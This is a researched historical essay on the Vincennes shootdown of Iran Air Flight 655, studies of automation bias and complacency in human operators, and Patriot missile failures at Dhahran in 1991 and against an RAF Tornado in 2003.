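That morning, armed speedboats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. A helicopter crew from Vincennes reported that one of the boats had fired at them. Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats and opened fire at 6.43 Universal Time. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off for Dubai on a course that passed almost over the cruiser. The table follows Fogarty's timeline, with distances in nautical miles.

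| Time | Distance from Vincennes | Recorded altitude (feet) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 6.48 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor looks for it in the airline schedule |
| 6.49 | 40 | 4,000 | First radio warning |
| 6.50 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor reports a possible F-14; the forward gun jams |
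| 6.51 | 29 | 7,000 | The crew reports that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 6.52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 6.53 | 16 | 11,230 | Last warning on the civilian frequency; later in this minute, first report of a descent to reach the captain |
| 6.54 | 12 | 12,370 | The captain turns the firing key at 5 seconds past; missiles leave at 22 seconds past |
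| 6.54.43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The captain, Will Rogers, focused on the boats for most of this time. When one gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its other gun, throwing books and loose equipment across the combat centre. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the suggestion that the aircraft might be an airliner. By the time he turned the key, the ship had tracked the aircraft for about seven minutes, and he had known of a possible threat for about four. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles.

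The unanswered warnings were weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile, though they counted heavily against it. Most went out on a military distress frequency, and crews of arriving ships had been briefed that airliners would not reply on it. The others used the civilian distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not monitoring it, because the pilot was busy climbing and talking to two control centres. The messages addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by course and speed, so a pilot who heard one might not have known it was meant for him. The cruiser had only one radio for civilian frequencies, and retuning it to reach air traffic control could take an hour.

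At 20 miles Rogers also ordered the crew to lock a fire-control radar on the aircraft as a warning, which an airliner has no equipment to detect. The recorded button presses suggest that the warning lock never happened. One operator requested the radar more than twenty times while the officer who had to authorise it pressed the wrong buttons, and the system assigned a radar only after Rogers had turned the key. The captain's air-warfare adviser nevertheless remembered the aircraft veering, apparently in response to the lock, although its recorded course varied by less than ten degrees during the whole flight.

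### The query gate over the airfield

An IFF set sends a radio query, and equipment on an aircraft replies with a mode and a code. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The Navy had intelligence that Iranian F-14s replied in Mode II with the code 1100. Flight 655 replied in Mode III with the code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit.

Vincennes had two ways of reading these replies. Aegis queried every track about once a minute and matched each reply to a track. The identification supervisor had a separate display that showed replies from one area he chose. He set that area with a range gate, which accepts only replies that arrive after a certain delay and therefore from a certain distance.

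The supervisor selected the new aircraft while it was still close to the runway, so the gate lay over Bandar Abbas. As the aircraft flew away, its symbol stayed selected, but the gate did not follow because an operator had to move it by hand. According to Fogarty, the supervisor kept the aircraft selected for almost 90 seconds with the gate still over the airfield. During that time the display would have shown the reply of any military aircraft parked there, and the supervisor would have taken it for the selected aircraft's reply. When he announced a possible F-14, the airliner was already about 13 miles from the runway.

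A reply from the ground at that distance would not normally have reached the ship. That morning, however, layers of air near the sea were bending radio waves along the surface, which greatly increased their range. This effect is called ducting. Fogarty's explanation is a reconstruction, since nobody identified the aircraft that replied, and Crist called the ducting theory only plausible.

A genuine Mode II reply would have nearly proved that the aircraft was military, since Airbus had never delivered an airliner equipped to send one. The reliability of the reading therefore depended on how often the display showed another aircraft's reply, which the crew had no reason to consider. Aegis recorded only Mode III for this track. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports to the command team, said he queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. He still believed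 it was an F-14. Iranian military aircraft sometimes replied in Mode III too, so the second reading did not rule out a fighter.

The F-14 report then seemed to come from more than one source. Several people thought the ship's signals-intelligence team had also reported a fighter, but the team denied having done so. An operator labeled the aircraft's symbol on the large screen "F-14".

### Climbing in the data, descending in the reports

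The ship's tapes show the airliner climbing steadily, as do the airliner's own altitude signals and data from USS Sides. Crew members read the rising figures aloud in recorded radio warnings, giving the altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, within about three minutes.

When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending. Crowe put the time between the first such report and the decision to fire at 20 to 30 seconds. In that time the airliner flew two or three miles and, at its recorded rate of climb, gained roughly 500 to 800 feet. The coordinator was reporting a loss of 1,000 feet per mile, or 2,000 to 3,000 feet over that distance. Three others supported him, but Crowe doubted that they had reached their conclusion independently. They shared a crowded voice circuit with the coordinator, who broke in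 whenever he could and was eventually shouting.

Rogers relied on his air-warfare adviser, who sat beside him. The adviser relayed the report without checking the console in front of him, where the correct altitude was available. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

After the shooting, several operators remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The wreckage fell through that height about half a minute after the missiles hit, and Fogarty thought at least one man was remembering the altitude from that moment. That would explain some of the testimony, but not why anyone reported a descent before the launch.

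### The reused track number

Vincennes first tracked the airliner under the number 4474. The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, detected the same aircraft and reported it over the data link as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks and automatically kept only 4131, so that both ships would use one number. It did not alert the operators to the change. 4474 was then free for reuse.

About three minutes later the British warship Manchester used the number 4474 to report a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Dotterway, who interviewed Rogers, writes that Rogers asked what 4474 was doing as the airliner approached 20 miles. Someone typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen. The figures that came up belonged to an American A-6 attack jet, which was descending at about 459 knots. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the Navy's chief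 historian, presents this exchange as fact.

Fogarty concluded that track numbers had not been mixed up because he found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But Rogers's account concerns 4474. Fogarty's own timeline shows the strike aircraft entering the system under that number, and an operator on Vincennes selecting it for five seconds at 6.52, when the strike aircraft was flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, much closer to the strike aircraft's speed than to the airliner's actual 383. Two men also remembered a descent beginning by the time the airliner was 20 miles away, a distance it reached in the same minute.

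The timing fits the last reports to Rogers less well. The jet's track disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, probably before the coordinator began his reports. One wrong answer also does not explain why the coordinator kept reporting lower altitudes mile after mile.

Dotterway tried to show statistically that the crew had seen two aircraft. She plotted the altitudes that crew members remembered, removed those that roughly matched the airliner's real path, and found that the rest lay close to a descending line, with a correlation of −0.84. Adding the strike aircraft's recorded position strengthened the correlation to −0.90. But the airliner was climbing, so removing the memories that matched its path makes a descent likely to appear whatever caused the remaining errors. *The Vincennes Incident*, a later article from the same school, presents the swapped numbers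 as only one possible explanation. The ship's list of recorded circuits omits the internal one the command team used, so nobody can replay the question or the answer.

### Expectation and displays

Navy medical specialists whom Fogarty consulted offered a psychological explanation, "scenario fulfilment". In their view, the coordinator had become convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and under stress he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. This would explain the repeated reports and the crew's failure to check them. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend, an Iranian patrol plane was in a position to guide an attacker, and the ship was already in a fight. The explanation's weakness is that it could apply to almost any mistake that matched what people expected. The specialists also arrived after the hearings had closed.

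Fogarty suggested two simpler possibilities. The coordinator may have confused altitude with range on his text display, where the altitude was rising and the range was falling. Or he may have called out only ranges, and listeners may have mistaken "eleven, ten, nine" for altitudes in thousands of feet.

Better displays would have made either mistake easier to catch. The large screen did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so operators had to remember its last altitude and compare it with the new one. The screen also drew the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. Flight 655 was three to four miles from the centre, well inside the airway, but the crew treated its position as suspicious.

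The adviser did not look at the display he had, so a better one would not have helped. Crist blamed him for this, and also noted that a change in the ship's organisation had removed a safeguard. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer at the console where a second check should have been made.

These explanations are compatible. The query gate probably produced the F-14 label, and expectation and the displays kept it in place. The reused number may have added a false speed and an early hint of a descent. The evidence for the gate is stronger, because Fogarty's analysts could reconstruct the operator's actions from the tapes.

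### The captain's earlier choices

The airliner's approach limited the time Rogers had to decide, but he was partly responsible for being in a gun battle when it arrived. Cox writes that Rogers had repeatedly lobbied for a more active role and took the ship 50 miles from its air-defence station before the squadron commander countermanded the move. In Fogarty's timeline, the same commander ordered Vincennes north that morning, so it is unclear how much of the move was Rogers's own idea. After the helicopter reported gunfire, Rogers turned back at full speed and entered Iranian waters. According to Cox, the boats were not attacking merchant ships then and had fired one short burst, probably as a warning.

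The rules allowed Rogers to pursue attackers into Iranian waters if they remained a threat, and the boats had turned towards his ships. His superior approved the gunfire, though Cox says the superior did not know where Vincennes was. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. But without the battle, Rogers could have watched the air picture himself, and an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas would have looked less like part of an attack.

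### What USS Sides concluded

The frigate Sides tracked the same aircraft with less advanced equipment. Its captain, David Carlson, had heard the F-14 report from Vincennes. He saw the aircraft climbing steadily, without the radar emissions typical of an F-14. It did not react when he ordered a missile radar aimed at it. Cox writes that Carlson judged it to be an airliner but did not transmit this, because he assumed Vincennes had better information.

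Fogarty's timeline gives a more cautious account of Carlson's conclusion, recording that he considered the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He then turned his attention to the Iranian patrol plane. Two of his crew said they had recognised a regular airline flight and told the officer in charge of weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Another crew member described people in the combat centre yelling about a commercial aircraft.

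Either conclusion would have given Rogers a check from a different radar and crew. The message would have taken a few seconds, and Sides did use the radio in the last minute to warn the airliner. Rogers might still have believed his own team over Carlson.

### "Performed as designed"

Crowe concluded that Aegis "performed as designed" and that its data were accurate. The tapes support his conclusion about the sensors. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on the system's information. The crew trusted one another over the machine's correct output, so their error was not the usual automation bias.

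In the same document, Crowe asked for more work on the displays. He had visited a mock-up of the system with the defense secretary, and he thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty asked the Navy to reconsider the missing altitude display and to find a way to make the query gate follow the selected aircraft. Both features had worked as their designers intended, so the verdict that the whole system "performed as designed" points to faults in the design.

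Crowe argued that neither the F-14 report nor the altitude report was critical, because Rogers would have had to treat any silent aircraft approaching from that airfield during a battle as a threat. An attacker could also have been climbing. If he was right, better displays would not have saved Flight 655, and the cause lay more in the rules, the battle and the choice of where to fight. Crist, however, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers's conduct gives Crist's view some support. He held fire at 20 miles because he had no electronic evidence of an attack, so a report that the aircraft was climbing might have led him to hold fire again, though he had only seconds left to hear it.

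The crew's errors also shaped the first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially said the plane was diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its air corridor, and sending signals typical of an F-14. Fogarty's findings contradicted all of this. Crowe also placed the cruiser in international waters, but later admitted this was wrong.

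Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action and held that Iran shared responsibility for the shooting because it let an airliner fly towards a battle. Crist had censured one officer, but in a memorandum that the U.S. Department of Defense released with the report, the defense secretary told him to withdraw the censure. Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, at the end of his tour. Cox writes that many Iranians still believe the shooting was deliberate.

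Crist agreed to correct the order that classified every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. Fogarty advised against changing the rules of engagement, but asked for clearer radio warnings, training that included simulated airliners and a study of how stress affects crews. The Navy later funded a research programme on decisions under stress. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy fighter.

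## What researchers learned about people supervising fast machines, 1983 to 2000

The Vincennes crew had accurate figures on their consoles but still misjudged what the aircraft was doing. By then, psychologists had spent years studying people who work alongside automatic systems, mostly in chemical plants and airline cockpits. One of them had already explained why such people tend to fail when they are needed most.

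### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noticed that designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that the designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operators. In practice, the operators watch the machine and take over when it fails.

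Operators who take over from an automated system need skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may control the process no better than a novice. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, so the task is harder than the one they used to do every day.

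The operator also needs to know what the process is doing, which takes time to learn. In manually run plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once must decide with very little information. The captain of Vincennes, who was fighting speedboats when the airliner took off, had a few minutes at most.

Experiments from around 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

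Bainbridge thought that checking a computer's decisions as it made them was "an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster. The person can therefore judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is also a poor basis for accepting or rejecting them.

Bainbridge's remedies depended on how quickly a failure developed. For failures that develop within seconds, designers need a reliable automatic response, and if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, heavily drilled responses can give operators more time. If a person must check each decision, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Operators of the most reliable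 systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

These remedies do not suit air defence well. Operators can often shut down a chemical plant safely, but a crew that shuts down its system during a missile attack has no defence. A computer slow enough for a person to follow may be too slow to intercept a missile.

"Ironies of Automation" is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, some of which complicate it. In one study, performance was worse with a computer's help because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it more often when they were busy. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley later distinguished between misuse of automation (relying on it too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). They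 found that people differed so much that it was hard to predict who would use automation and when.

### Missed failures and slow recovery

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people stop checking a machine that behaves steadily. Forty volunteers used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the program missed. For some volunteers, the program missed a constant share of the faults, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

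After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the steady program caught roughly a third of the faults it missed, while those with the changeable program caught about four-fifths. The researchers called the poorer monitoring "complacency". It occurred even with a steady program that missed almost half the faults. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the faults, however the program behaved. This suggests that people divert attention from the machine to their other work, and that a crew may monitor well on a quiet watch but badly in a battle.

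Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied how people take over when automation fails. Volunteers solved route-planning problems with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. Its role ranged from suggesting options to making every decision. When it failed, people who had worked under full automation made decisions more slowly than those who had planned manually. They also understood the situation less well, though they had seen the same information. These problems were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. The researchers thought the main cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching the system solve it.

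One way to prevent complacency is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates these effects with a simple neural network, describes this method as established. An air-defence unit can do this in exercises, but not during a missile attack.

### Following an aid that is wrong

The machines in the two 1990s experiments above failed by missing things or by stopping, but a machine can also give a wrong instruction. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Linda Skitka, describes an experiment that she, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Eighty students each dealt with 100 events on a simulated flight display, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for handling them. The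 researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

The aid was right about 88 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. A student who missed an unannounced event made an error of omission, and one who followed a wrong instruction made an error of commission. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. The last figure in the third row can be calculated from the others.

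| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it, and followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented these figures as a warning about modern cockpits, but did not mention that the aided group did better overall. Its members gained about eleven correct responses from the aid and lost about six.

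Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how much those failures cost. Let $q$ be the share of events on which the aid fails, and $r$ the cost of an error on one of those events relative to an ordinary error. In this experiment the aid added about 0.127 correct responses per event when it was right and removed about 0.515 when it failed, so it helps on balance if

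$$0.127\,(1-q) > 0.515\,r\,q$$

If all errors are equally bad, the aid is worth having as long as it fails on fewer than about 20 per cent of events. If errors made when the aid fails are a hundred times worse than other errors, as they might be when it labels an airliner a fighter, it must fail on fewer than about one event in 400. This assumes that people check a more reliable aid as often as a less reliable one. They probably check it less, which would make the requirement stricter.

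The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so simple overconfidence does not explain their errors. They guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, but its announcements of events and its instructions were each right 94 per cent of the time. They followed it even though they knew it made mistakes. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both kinds.

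Skitka's team then tried several remedies on 144 other students, 96 of whom worked in pairs and 48 alone. Neither working with a partner nor adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction made a difference to either kind of error. Students whose training described the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

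### What the Navy tested after Vincennes

The Navy set up its research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), in response to the Stark and Vincennes incidents. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why identifying an aircraft is difficult. A crew with complete data would use about twelve variables, most of which have overlapping values for threats and harmless aircraft. Crews generally treated an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many threatening and harmless aircraft fly between those altitudes. How a reading changes can be more informative than its current value, so a crew has to remember earlier readings for several aircraft at once.

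*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) reports 148 errors by ten teams in a simulator of an Aegis combat centre. The most common were losing track of the overall situation (33 cases) and failing to act on a teammate's message (21 cases). In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant a hostile aircraft's. In later tests, some experienced officers remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Both mistakes resemble possible explanations for the Vincennes crew's false reports of a descent. They make those explanations more believable but cannot show which one occurred.

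The programme then built a prototype display that left the decisions to the officers. It plotted each aircraft's past altitude and range, and listed the evidence for and against treating it as a threat, along with the assumptions behind each view. In the later version, an arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, a feature Admiral Crowe had asked for in 1988. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues write in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996) that officers using conventional systems still had to work this out for themselves.

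Eight expert teams each went through two crowded peacekeeping scenarios with an earlier version of the prototype and two without it. With the prototype, they identified more of the important aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario, but not late in it. They also took timely defensive action against imminent threats more often and spent less time passing basic data to one another. According to the paper's abstract, they sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, but the detailed results show a decrease only in some kinds of clarification.

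This is good evidence that the display helped crews notice threats and respond to them, which the Stark's crew had failed to do. It is much weaker evidence about the opposite error, firing on harmless aircraft, because the researchers did not report how often teams did this with and without the display. The officers rated the list of evidence highly for avoiding such mistakes, but that was their opinion. The researchers had expected warnings and radar lock-ons to come later with the display, but the number of them did not change. Morrison and colleagues suggest that officers with a better picture of the situation might have felt able to wait, but the display could equally have had no effect on their willingness to wait.

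Scoring was a problem throughout. The scenarios usually ended with the aircraft flying away, as most real encounters do, so there was often no right answer to compare a decision with. The programme's final experiment combined the displays with training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither, and reports that getting observers to agree on a team's score had been a major challenge.

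### From students and simulators to combat crews

Professional pilots made some of the same errors as the students. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Evidently, experienced people who know the correct rule may still not follow it under pressure.

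The students' error rates are harder to apply to combat. The students knew that their gauges were always right, so following the aid when it contradicted them was clearly a mistake. A combat crew's radar, IFF and intelligence reports can all be wrong, and sometimes the machine is right when everything else disagrees with it. The students' aid also failed on 12 of 100 events within about an hour. A military system may work for months without a serious failure, which probably makes monitoring worse, but no laboratory has tested this by keeping volunteers at a screen for months. The experiment also lacked fear and the risk of death, which could make people either more careful or more likely to accept the first answer.

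The officers who dealt with the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 also had a better source available, but unlike the students, they used it. They also had colleagues at other command posts looking at different displays, and in June 1980 the reported numbers made no sense. The experiments on automation bias don't explain the Vincennes shooting either, because the crew relied on one another and not on the machine. The TADMUS findings about memory and teamwork come closer to explaining it. The studies give good reason to expect trained crews to make these kinds of error, but no way to calculate how often.

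### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Other researchers thought that studying individual operators missed the main cause of accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, which means that steps follow one another with little time or slack to intervene. A decision window of a few seconds is an extreme case of tight coupling. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they happen rarely.

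Perrow saw no good way to organise a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires drilled obedience to central rules. Safeguards also add parts that can interact. The alarm of June 1980, for example, came from a message that NORAD sent only to check its lines.

Todd La Porte, a political scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin spent long periods with crews of US aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and the staff of a nuclear power plant, all of whom did dangerous work with few serious accidents. These organisations put safety ahead of output, trained constantly, had people check one another's work, and let whoever knew most make the decisions when things got busy. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor could stop operations if they saw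 a hazard. This research became known as high-reliability theory. The researchers chose organisations that were already doing well, so they could not tell whether failing organisations had followed the same practices.

Scott Sagan tested both theories on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case should have favoured La Porte, because the armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accident, and no accidental nuclear war had happened. But Sagan found many near misses in the records. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. A test tape simulating such a launch had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. The operators realised their mistake only after the predicted time of impact. In the alarm of November 1979, test data again reached people watching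 for a real attack.

Sagan also found a safeguard that could have caused the error it was meant to prevent. The air force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber circling near the Thule radar in Greenland so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack or a broken line. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the Thule base. If it had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the crew who were supposed to explain why.

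Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this record better, and that organisations learned less from near misses than La Porte's account implied. Officers had reasons to hide an incident or blame a subordinate, and secrecy kept units from learning from each other's experience. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had described how some organisations achieve unusual safety and had never claimed that accidents could be ruled out. The dispute is hard to settle because neither theory specifies how many accidents would count against it, and both sides can cite a near miss as evidence, one of hidden danger and the other of a safeguard that worked.

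Even so, carriers differ from missile warning and air defence in how their crews learn, and the difference matters for both theories. A carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft day after day and sees at once when something goes wrong. An air-defence crew may never fire at a real target, so it has to learn from exercises, which contain only the surprises their planners thought to include.

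## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 1991 to 2003

The US Army fielded the Patriot in January 1984 and first used it against enemy missiles in the Gulf War of 1991. Patriot batteries have since made both kinds of error an air defence can make. In 1991 one battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and in the Iraq war of 2003 Patriots destroyed two friendly jets.

### How a battery classifies a track

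A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers, and a control van from which two people run the engagement. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a battalion usually has about six batteries, coordinated by its command post. The radar sends out pulses, and the computer joins successive echoes from one object into a track. It compares the track's flight path with stored descriptions of aircraft and several kinds of missile, including anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The computer also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. A missile can't answer, so the system treats the lack of a reply as evidence that the object is a missile.

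*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that Patriot crews can identify tracks themselves or let the computer do it, regardless of how they have set the launch controls.

| Engagement setting | What starts a launch | What prevents or ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | An operator approves the computer's proposal | The operator does nothing, or aborts the missile in flight |
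| Automatic | The computer fires when a track meets its criteria and a launcher is ready | An operator intervenes in time, or aborts the missile in flight |

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley, the Army psychologist, that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against Soviet nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have intercepted missiles at the edge of space, in a war where a mistaken launch would hardly have mattered. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are often ambiguous. Hawley took part in studies before 1984 that found the automatic logic too brittle for use against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. He also criticises automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, because it gives operators few chances to influence an engagement without stopping it.

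### The missed missile at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there had been running for more than 100 hours and did not fire. GAO traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The computer tracked a missile by using its speed and the time of its last echo to predict where it would next appear. It then processed only the echoes from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. At Dhahran the computer put the gate in the wrong place, whereas on the Vincennes an operator had left a similar gate over an airfield.

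The computer's clock counted tenths of a second since the last restart. To turn the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply it by one tenth, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The machine's 24-bit registers cut the number short. GAO gives the accumulated error after 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, as 0.3433 seconds. The error in each tenth was therefore

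$$\frac{0.3433}{3{,}600{,}000} \approx 0.000000095 \text{ seconds}$$

The timing error is harmless for a few hours, but it grows with running time. GAO lists a displacement of 687 metres, which is how far a missile moving at 2,000 metres per second travels in 0.3433 seconds. However, GAO's text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the displacement about 575 metres. The last column of the table is scaled up from a 20 per cent shift that Israeli crews recorded after eight hours.

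| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

A Patriot can no longer track a Scud once the area its radar searches has shifted by about 50 per cent, so the battery at Dhahran had probably been unable to track Scuds for more than three days. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock and taken 60 to 90 seconds. But the designers had expected the Patriot to be used against Soviet aircraft in Europe, in batteries that moved every few hours, and nobody had told the Dhahran crew how often to restart.

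The Army's Patriot office had the Israeli data by 11 February. Its officials assumed other users did not run their systems for eight hours at a time, and they never calculated when the error would become disabling. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. GAO says the software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day too late. *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (The Seattle Times, 1991) describes Army documents that date its arrival in Saudi Arabia to 24 February. Both dates may be right, since GAO blames the delay on wartime transport.

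Semi-automatic mode would not have helped, because an operator can only approve or reject a target that the computer has found. Recorded data could have exposed the fault earlier, as it did in Israel. American commanders had portable recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other problems caused by long running times, and GAO checked the corrected calculation.

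### What the Army concluded from 1991

The failure at Dhahran did little harm to the Patriot's reputation. President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, its manufacturer, that the missile had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, according to MIT Technology Review. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that GAO later found the Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47. In 2024, Kahn and colleagues still wrote of its "consistent success" in the Gulf War.

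According to Hawley, the Army took the 1991 war as proof that Patriot's automatic mode worked. Crews had told stories of close calls with friendly aircraft in that mode, but none had ended in a shooting. In 1992 Hawley reviewed the research on people and automation, including studies like those in which volunteers checked a machine less and less when it performed steadily, and wrote a paper advising caution. He also argued the point with the people who developed the system and its training, but says he did not persuade them. The Army then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less. By 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

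Several of the Army's own operational tests had also shown the computer misclassifying tracks, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army programme for matching equipment to the soldiers who use it. Engineers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training never covered it. Developers assumed that operators would catch the computer's errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Reviewers often recorded such problems as isolated training issues for someone to fix later, and most were never fixed. Crews meanwhile absorbed a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

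One of the Army's investigators later told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in 2003. This account is Hawley's own, and the paper remained unpublished until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily judge how specific its warnings were. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system.

### The British Tornado

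According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units in 2003 were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They were not assigned to shoot at aircraft, and they targeted both jets only because crews and computers misidentified them as missiles.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the eight contributory factors found by an RAF board of inquiry.

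One factor was the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had based it on the many types available worldwide, so it was broad enough to fit a descending jet. The board thought it should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

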